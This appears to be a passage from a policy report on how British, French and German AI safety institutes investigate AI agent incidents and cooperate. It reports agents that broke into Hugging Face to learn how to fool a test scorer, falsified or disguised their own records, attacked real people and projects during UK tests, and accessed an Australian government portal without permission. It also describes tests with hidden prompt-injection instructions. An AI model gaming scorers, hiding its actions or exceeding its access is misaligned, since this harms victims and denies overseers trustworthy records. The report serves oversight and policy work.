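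The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six because their first data were too limited. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that helped to plan an attack but did not carry it out. The researchers eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

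Even these transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them. The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records, apparently to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as something else. The cases the researchers found were small and obvious. They saw no agent succeed in deleting its history, but they could not rule it out. An investigator therefore can't trust an agent's transcript the way an air accident investigator trusts a flight recorder.

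Nobody could read so much material in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, at a cost of about $400,000 in usage credits, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and judging the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied. A government team should have at least two unrelated models ready for this work, including one on its own computers that will not refuse to read an attacker's commands.

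The researchers could not run the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that outsiders could not test whether the model would have gone further in other circumstances.

The terms of the investigation also limited what the researchers could ask and publish. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis ran to 91 pages, against 37 for OpenAI's own technical report. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how far the intruders had got and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The researchers took no payment and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they had marked.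 The public still has mainly OpenAI's own account of why the company missed the signs in May, which is the most embarrassing question.

The outside analysis was valuable despite these limits because it changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI (2026) had written in its first public statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*, that the models were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Many of them already had the answers but believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The difference matters to a government because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped these agents, whereas giving them solvable tasks might have.

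### What the European bodies did in those weeks

The BSI commented on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted its involvement. A spokesperson called the escape serious and warned that an AI could use the same abilities to cut off a city's electricity, according to Reuters' *Bundesregierung: Autonomer Angriff der KI von OpenAI ist "Paradigmenwechsel"* (2026). The BSI thought a rapid series of such incidents unlikely for now, because an AI needs a lot of resources to break out of a laboratory.

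That reassurance looked weak three days later, when agents that UK AISI was testing began to act against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, so they did not need to break out. UK AISI says this was common practice among testers. The BSI may have been right that escapes are hard, but it was answering too narrow a question. Someone who ran such tests every week would probably have told ministers that many agents already had internet access.

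After the incident, the digital ministry spoke of a paradigm shift in what agents can do and demanded access to frontier models for European companies and security agencies. Such access would have helped Germany prepare, but an investigation also requires the developer's records. cep's *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, a commentary from a European policy think tank, argues that European authorities are largely unable to scrutinise the American developers' testing practices independently.

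OpenAI cited tests that UK AISI had run before the attack as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long cyber operations, and concluded that these abilities also worked against real systems. From 28 July, the institute had an incident of its own to investigate.

France's role is harder to establish. Hugging Face has French founders, so ANSSI had reason to take an interest. But neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's July statement lists ANSSI, INESIA, the BSI or UK AISI among those helping with the investigation. OpenAI named CrowdStrike, a private security company, as well as METR and Redwood. The public bodies may still have helped in confidence, as cyber agencies often do.

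Alliancy's *La cyberdéfense de l’État face à une double menace* reports that the British incident later came up at a press event at Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity centre. The centre wants organisations to share lessons confidentially after every attack. Officials at the event said that the state struggled to recruit and keep technical experts, which would limit any French investigation too.

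### When the testers cause the incident

An AI incident is much easier to analyse when the investigator owns the systems, as UK AISI's own incident shows. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had submitted malicious code to a real software project, and stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert.

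The institute had run one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

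The institute found that no harm had resulted, but this was partly luck. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected a trap opened the code in an isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that in several cases people's vigilance had prevented harm and that there was no technical barrier as a backup.

Some of the causes were the institute's own mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons also notes, citing the institute's technical report. Staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as the models improved.

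| Weakness | What UK AISI changed or announced |
|---|---|
| Open internet access in this type of test | Detailed network controls, with staff having to justify any access |
| General security monitoring, which raised the alarm only afterwards | Monitoring that can flag or block an action during the test |
| Faulty or unsolvable tasks | Extra checks that the intended solution works |
| Similar behaviour that staff may have missed before | An audit of past evaluations |

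The institute notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users the agent had approached. It published its findings and said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. It needed one because, like OpenAI, it was now investigating a failure of its own controls.

In the Australian case, the victim was a government. An OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines accessed information without permission on a statistics portal connected with Medicare, the public health insurance system. This reportedly happened in June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. Australia said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider breach, The Tribune reports. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the case "very worrying" in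 a BBC interview, according to dpa.

If those dates are right, at least ten weeks passed before the government knew. OpenAI may not have known either for much of that time. In late July it was still reviewing older activity and finding other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials. But a public body that hears of an intrusion after ten weeks may already have deleted the logs it needs to check the developer's account.

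### Who has to be told?

European law has several reporting duties, but most of them fall on the victim of a cyberattack.

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay |
| EU: organisation under the NIS 2 rules | Significant cyber incident | National cyber authority, in Germany the BSI | First warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |
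| EU and UK: organisation responsible for personal data | Breach likely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| UK: essential services and some digital companies | Incident with a substantial effect on the service | The regulator responsible | 72 hours |

The duty in the first row, which comes from the EU AI Act, is the only one aimed at AI developers, but it fits the Hugging Face case badly. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of a limited amount of private data does not clearly qualify. The internal model behind most of the attack was also never on the market, so the duty applies most clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about one agent in twenty.

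The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers is more precise, setting a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. For OpenAI, the deadline would have been about 25 July. OpenAI did not mention such a report in its July statement, though it could have made one confidentially. The AI Office had no power to punish a failure to report until 2 August.

The Act will also require makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. This will have little practical effect before December 2027, because the main high-risk rules have been postponed until then at the earliest.

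Britain has no general law requiring AI developers to report incidents to UK AISI or any other public body, which the Commons committee listed as a weakness. The institute learns of an incident if the developer chooses to tell it, a regulator passes on a victim's report, or newspapers cover it.

Even if Hugging Face had reported promptly on 16 July, it could only have told the authorities about an attack by unknown agents. OpenAI had the transcripts but had not yet noticed a problem. A useful system would send victims' and developers' reports to one office, with staff who can recognise when two odd descriptions refer to the same event.

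In October, ministers and officials asked for parts of such a system. The British government promised procedures for incidents with AI agents that would also cover support for the people affected. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged developers to investigate unexpected behaviour, but did not announce a legal duty to report it.

The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, went further, calling for regulation that goes beyond voluntary commitments and promises to be more careful next time, according to Presse Augsburg. She also demanded that people be able to tell whose agent they are dealing with, which Hugging Face could not do when it was attacked. But the agents in that attack used other people's credentials and experimented with falsifying their records, so a label would have helped only if the developer had attached it somewhere the agents could not reach.

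Her proposals on compliance checks and liability would need investigators too, because a court cannot hold a company liable until someone shows that its agent caused the damage.

### Did Germany lose its chance to learn?

One argument against founding an institute late is that evidence disappears, as it did in the Hugging Face case. When OpenAI rebuilt a damaged internal system in early July, it erased the messages that agents had exchanged there in May and June, because the people in charge did not realise what the messages were. Other records were lost when the agents' virtual machines restarted.

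OpenAI erased those messages before the attack on Hugging Face, when no outsider knew they existed, so even a fully staffed institute in Berlin could not have saved them. After 20 July, OpenAI preserved a good deal, including the model and the contents of the second message board. A legal duty on developers to keep agents' records for a fixed period would protect evidence next time, and the German government could propose one without having an institute.

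The other argument is that without a public investigator, the developer investigates itself. OpenAI invited the outside researchers, agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information from their report. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed the company, not the researchers, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access US transport accident investigators have, or lawmakers to require it after incidents above a set severity.

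This argument is better, but it supports giving institutes legal powers more than founding them early. UK AISI had more than 250 staff in June and years of experience with OpenAI, yet the company did not name it among the investigators. If AISI Deutschland had opened in January with 50 experts, OpenAI would have had no more obligation to give them access.

A testing institute may also be the wrong body to lead an investigation. It depends on developers for access to their next models, so it has a reason not to blame them. It may also use the same methods as the developer, as UK AISI did when it tested agents with reduced safeguards. UK AISI found some of those agents attacking outsiders two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In aviation, accident investigators are usually separate from the authorities that certify aircraft, because the certification may be part of the cause.

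Other organisations examined the incident even though Germany had no institute. Hugging Face cut off the intruders with its own staff, CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings and two research organisations explained why the agents acted as they did. German officials have the same access to the published reports as British officials. The BSI could also have helped a German victim secure its network and logs, which is routine work for a cyber agency.

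A fully staffed institute would still have been useful, first by giving better advice in July. When the BSI judged further incidents unlikely, experienced testers could have pointed out how many laboratories gave agents internet access and how many tests contained impossible tasks. Ministers could then have asked German universities and companies to check their own experiments that week, instead of waiting for the American reports in late August.

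The institute could also have tried to reproduce the behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available and GLM-5.2 was free to download. Staff could have given copies of each an unsolvable task on a sealed network to see whether they cheated or recruited one another. They would have needed OpenAI's permission to test GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards off. The results would have shown whether the problem was unique to the internal model, though they would not have explained that model's behaviour.

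Third, with Hugging Face's consent, a joint team from the institute and the BSI could have compared Hugging Face's own log of the attack with the transcripts and looked for actions missing from either. Wijk and colleagues did not do this. They relied mainly on two sets of data from OpenAI, some of which the agents had tampered with, while Hugging Face's log was made on machines that OpenAI did not control. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and may have made the comparison itself, but a public body would have had no stake in the result.

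Germany therefore missed some good advice and a chance to practise because of the delay, but it probably lost little evidence. Practice is hard to get from reading reports. The researchers at OpenAI needed three visits to learn which data they should have requested at the start, and a German team that had worked alongside them would know what to ask for next time.

It is less clear that Germany will be ready even when it has the staff. dpa-AFX lists the tasks announced at the launch as assessing the opportunities and risks of AI models, strengthening resilience, advising the government and working with partners on common standards, but not investigating incidents. The government could add that task now and ask OpenAI and Anthropic to agree in advance to preserve their records and admit a few German specialists after a serious incident. It could do both before settling the institute's legal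 form.

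## How do the three institutes work with one another and with other countries?

Britain, France and Germany have promised to help one another test AI, mainly by sharing methods and expertise. None of their public agreements requires one country to show another an unreleased model or confidential test results. Germany, which is still building its institute, can therefore learn from Britain how to run a test but may not be told the results of a particular one.

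### Agreements between the three

Germany and the UK made their promises in a joint statement, probably in June or July 2026, judging by the ministries it names. According to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the two countries will share best practice on evaluation, including what advanced models mean for cybersecurity. They will also align their research priorities and build capability through "exchanges of knowledge and expertise", which could mean anything from monthly calls to year-long secondments. The governments set no dates or staff numbers and did not mention testing models together.

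On 17 July, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) announced "future collaboration" between INESIA and its German counterpart, which formally launched six weeks later. The two institutes are to share best practices, exchange expertise and contribute to European efforts. Their collaboration takes up three sentences of the declaration, which covers computing power, investment and the industrial use of AI at much greater length. According to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026), the governments want the partnership to complement existing EU and UN arrangements.

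France and Germany have a more concrete link through their research bodies. DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports that DFKI and Inria agreed on 18 June to establish a joint AI centre. Inria is a member of INESIA, but DFKI is not part of the core of AISI Deutschland, which would therefore have to make its own arrangements to benefit from the centre.

The oldest link is between Britain and France. The British institute formed a partnership with Inria in February 2024, eleven months before INESIA existed, according to the UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024). There seems to be no newer public agreement between UK AISI and INESIA. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada among the "middle powers" that Britain would work with on AI security, according to Reuters'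 *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain and France signed a science deal a month later, but it covered other subjects. The UK government's *Millions to benefit from Sci Tech deal between UK and France* describes research on women's health and infectious diseases, and nearly £900,000 for a link between supercomputing centres, and does not mention either institute.

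Little is known about what the institutes have done under these agreements. Germany's exchanges with Britain and France had reportedly begun by August, but there is no public sign of a completed secondment, a joint Anglo-German or Franco-German test, or a confidential finding passed between institutes. Some of this may have happened in private, and private help can still be valuable. For example, UK AISI could explain to German colleagues how its agents came to act against real people in July and which network controls would have stopped them, so that Germany does not repeat the mistake in its first tests.

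### The network and Germany's missing seat

The UK and France also work together in an international network of which Germany is not itself a member. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator.

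Germany had endorsed the idea of such a network in Seoul but had no institute that could join when the network started. It was formally represented only by the European Commission's AI Office, which has to represent all 27 EU countries. France has its own seat and is also represented by the AI Office.

German bodies formed separate links with some of the network's members, but these did not give Germany a part in the network's tests. In October 2025 an AI safety institute at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, was working with Japan's institute to connect their tools for checking data and evaluating AI, according to DLR's *Overcoming borders for safe AI* (2025). The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes a declaration that also covers AI security.

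Pralle and colleagues interpret the statements with Britain and France as a sign that AISI Deutschland is to join the network. When the network met in Seoul in the summer of 2026, its members were still the original ten.

Germany would have a say in the network's guidance if it joined, but the guidance is public. NAAIMES (2026) published its first best practice document in July 2026, for outside organisations that test AI. According to the summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), testers should define the purpose of an evaluation before choosing the tests, record the settings so that others can compare results, continue to improve their methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and keep proper logs.

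INESIA published a companion piece on testing when time, computing power, access or expertise is short. It recommends asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with light tests and running more thorough ones only if the light tests find something. The advice suits the German institute in its present state. The piece also adds a little to the limited public record of INESIA's work.

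### A joint test of AI agents

The network's members have published three joint tests. The most recent, from July 2025, covered AI agents and shows how much two countries must settle before they can compare their results.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. In Singapore's strand, two models worked as agents, two others judged their work, and people then judged the same work. Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

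Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user's request was harmless, but the agent had to ignore an instruction hidden in a file or web page to send private data or money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but unclear or risky. For example, an agent told to post some tweets from a file had to notice that one contained a password.

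| Model | Role | Result, by language |
|---|---|---|
| A: larger, closed | Agent | Passed about 33–57% of tasks, 46% on average |
| B: smaller, open-weight | Agent | Passed about 14–35% of tasks, 23% on average |
| C: large, closed | Judge | Disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks |
| D: smaller, open-weight | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23–41% of tasks |

An agent could fail these tests without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or, on the unclear tasks, by being unable to operate its tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. The pass rate therefore partly measures how well an agent uses its tools, and a more skilled model could score higher without having better safeguards.

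The sample was also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and the main results come from a single run for each model and language. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages and treated the exercise mainly as a way to learn about testing methods, which was its stated purpose.

Much of that lesson was about translation. Each language needed its own version of the tasks and of 132 simulated tools, which are small programs that imitate services such as email or web search. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent might not find that person and could fail the task for reasons unrelated to safety. Most countries started with machine translation, which handled ordinary sentences better than code.

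The set-up was unrealistic in places. A simulated GitHub search tool rejected common commands that work on the real site, and agents kept using them. Some agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, which happened in English at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. One agent invented personal data for a fraudulent application and added a warning to use such simulations responsibly. Results like this are hard to interpret because the agent might have refused in a real office.

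Even human annotators disagreed about scoring. They could not easily agree, for instance, on whether it was unsafe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some forced difficult cases into pass or fail, while others set them aside.

The judge models made further errors, usually by being too lenient. When a task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, they classified the request as harmless. They disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on such judges to save staff would get its least reliable results in the languages where it probably had the fewest people to check them.

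French testers found that the instructions needlessly required the judges to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. The French team removed this step, added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, and tried the new version in a complete run with a model on their own computers. South Korea's team tested Model A at eleven levels of output randomness, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect on its behaviour.

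### Taking part without running the test

Not every member could make such checks. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the roles of all ten members in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations in the agent exercise, and Australia did so in both later exercises. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three.

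Kenya first annotated answers in Kiswahili and later wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran and scored those tasks with its own system. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not give a country control over it. They want each participant to have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. Canada was in a similar position, which suggests that national wealth does not fully explain this lack of control, though the published records do not show whether Canada chose its role.

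German was not among the nine languages, so translation would be an obvious first job for Germany's institute. The institute should do that work but also ask to run a model, because its staff would learn little about testing from translating other people's tasks.

The next joint test is overdue. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that leading models can complete would have grown more than tenfold in those sixteen months. The lessons about translation and scoring are still useful, but the results are of little use for assessing current models.

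### What Canada and Norway have agreed with Britain

Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), their institutes will regularly exchange information on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, and will explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. The governments also plan to work on compatible security standards, so that each country can recognise practices the other accepts.

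Britain and Canada intend to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", which is the biggest difference from the German agreement. France and Germany do not belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

These channels already have secure networks, staff with clearance and rules on who may read a report, so if UK AISI found that a model could help someone disable a power grid, it could in principle send Canada a secret report at once. Britain can also share secrets with France and Germany, directly or through NATO, but it would first need to know who at INESIA or AISI Deutschland may read them. If part of the report came from American intelligence, Britain would normally also need American consent.

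Norway is a better model for France and Germany because, like them, it is outside the Five Eyes. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, links UK AISI with AI Norway. It names the two countries' cyber agencies, the UK's NCSC and Norway's NSM, as the route for sharing cybersecurity practice. It also covers computing infrastructure and possible joint development and testing of AI for defence. But the ministers committed only to explore these areas, and the statement creates no legal rights or obligations.

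| | Canada | Norway | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Regular exchanges | Sharing of best practice | Sharing of best practice |
| Staff | Exchanges to be explored | No specific promise | "Exchanges of knowledge and expertise" |
| Joint tests | Coordinated evaluations to be explored | No specific promise | No specific promise |
| Route for cyber matters | Five Eyes cyber partnership | NCSC and NSM | No cyber agency named |
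| Route for sensitive reports | Five Eyes channels | None named | None named |

Apart from the Five Eyes channels, Canada has received little more from Britain than Germany has, since Britain and Canada have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Britain's memorandum with Australia includes joint research, according to the Australian Government (2026). Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so an unfinished institute is no reason for Germany to accept a vaguer promise.

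The most ambitious agreement is the one Britain made with the United States in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists joint tests, shared access to models and transfers of experts. Even so, the White House reportedly asked companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from British testers, which suggests that such agreements work only while both governments want to cooperate.

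Britain and Germany could still improve their cooperation with little effort by naming their national cybersecurity agencies, the NCSC and the BSI, as the route for urgent cyber findings, and by each choosing an official with the clearance to receive them. France could name its own agency, ANSSI, for the same purpose.

### The Paris declaration

France and the UK signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026, but Germany did not. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the other signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and nine companies. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The United States and China did not sign either.

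There seems to be no public explanation for Germany's absence. Opposition to the general aims is unlikely to be the reason, since Germany had agreed that summer to work with both France and Britain on AI safety. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, signed although the German government did not.

| Subject | Commitment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | A date, a body to run the repository and a rule on what counts as sensitive |
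| Developers | Disclose capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation and be able to shut models down, including during training | A right for any particular institute to test a model |
| Incidents | Share information and early warnings, and offer whistleblowers confidential channels | A reporting deadline and an office that receives the reports |
| Liability | Recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | A promise to pass such a law |

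The declaration includes no deadlines, inspections or penalties. Some of its wording also lets developers carry on as before. The signatories support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States two months earlier, could sign this without changing its policy. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but no British authority has the power to impose such standards on frontier developers.

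The joint test showed that a pass rate means little unless the reader knows whether refusing a harmless request counts as a failure. If UK AISI and INESIA used the promised standard format to report the task, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the scoring rule, a hospital or a ministry could compare their findings.

The declaration also has some value even though nobody can enforce it. Nine governments and nine companies would probably not have agreed quickly on a binding text, and parliaments can ask about a public promise. In a year's time, a British or French parliamentary committee could count how many findings the institutes had published in the agreed format, although this will be harder because the signatories didn't set a date themselves.

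### What the institutes may not be able to share

In ordinary work, developers' confidentiality terms are probably a bigger obstacle to cooperation than official secrecy. An institute that receives an unreleased model cannot simply share it with a partner, and may not be free to say that it is testing it. Britain's early access to Mythos therefore did not give the BSI access. UK AISI could ask developers to approve a few partner institutes in advance, at least to receive a summary of the results. Developers might well agree to share a summary after a release, but they would be more reluctant to let another government see the model beforehand.

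In its piece for the network, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, as well as details of jailbreaks. This is sensible for publication, but if institutes apply the same rule to one another, they will know least about one another's work on weapons, where a mistake could kill the most people.

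France and Germany face a different problem because they belong to the EU. When Germany agreed to cooperate with Britain, the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the cooperation reflected Germany's EU membership and the powers of the AI Office. A developer that lets UK AISI share a finding with the German institute may worry that the finding will reach the EU regulator in Brussels. Britain and Germany could reduce this worry by agreeing in writing what the German institute may pass on, as far as EU law allows.

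The institutes also differ greatly in size. Britain would at first lose more from an exchange than it gained, because every expert it sent to Berlin would be unavailable in London when the next model arrived.

Germany needs something to offer in return, and knowledge of industrial control systems is a good candidate. UK AISI already tests models on a simulated network that includes such systems, and German manufacturers and the BSI could help make the next simulation more realistic.

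### One European institute or several?

Britain, France and Germany could avoid many of these difficulties by pooling their experts in one institute. Few people can build a cyber range or detect cheating by a model, and three governments now compete for them. If France and Germany each built test suites like UK AISI's, they would use scarce staff to produce something that already exists.

A single institute could also be more convenient for developers, who would have to prepare a model for only one team. It would have more bargaining power, because a company could not offer a model to the friendliest of three institutes and ignore the others. Smaller European countries could use its findings without founding their own institutes.

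An EU institute could build on the AI Office, which has legal powers and ran tests in the network's agent exercise. But it would exclude Britain, which has the most experience. A separate body that included Britain would lack the AI Office's powers unless the EU changed its law. The AI Office is also a regulator, so developers might voluntarily share less with it than with UK AISI.

National secrets are another reason for separate institutes. A government testing whether a model could break into its defence networks has to tell the testers something about those networks. France and Germany are unlikely to give such details to a body with staff from many countries, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. France and Germany would each need a national team for this work even if they pooled everything else.

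Separate teams can also catch one another's mistakes, as the French team did with the judges' instructions. If a single European institute had scored every model with a faulty method, ministers in all the member countries would have received the same wrong scores.

This benefit is smaller if the teams share too many tasks and tools. Many of the network's tasks came from the same public collections, and Germany may well start with UK AISI's published software. Repeating a British test with British tools would catch a mistake in running the test, but it could easily miss a flaw in the tools. The institutes therefore need to duplicate some work deliberately, each using its own tasks and scoring.

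The best reason to keep national institutes is that a government needs its own experts to understand a partner's findings. If the British government warned the German government that a model had completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, someone in the German government would have to judge what this meant for German hospitals. Without an expert, ministers could only accept or ignore the warning, whereas someone who had run such tests would ask whether the network had active defenders and how many tokens the model had used.

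A pooled institute could also reproduce the inequality that Adan and colleagues found in the joint tests. Britain and France might run the models while other members supplied translations and money. Those members would belong to a capable institute but have few people at home who could question its results.

The three governments should therefore share the work of building tests, but each should keep its own team that can run them. Britain could continue to lead on cyber ranges and France, through LNE, on measurement, while Germany could contribute industrial systems. The German team would still need access to models, which dividing the work within Europe cannot guarantee.

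The institutes could try this now on an open-weight model, because they would need neither a developer's permission nor a secret channel. Each would run the same tests separately and share its results with the others before publication. Matching results would give ministers a better reason to trust one institute's findings about a closed model that the other two had been unable to test. If the results differed, the institutes could find out why before an emergency.
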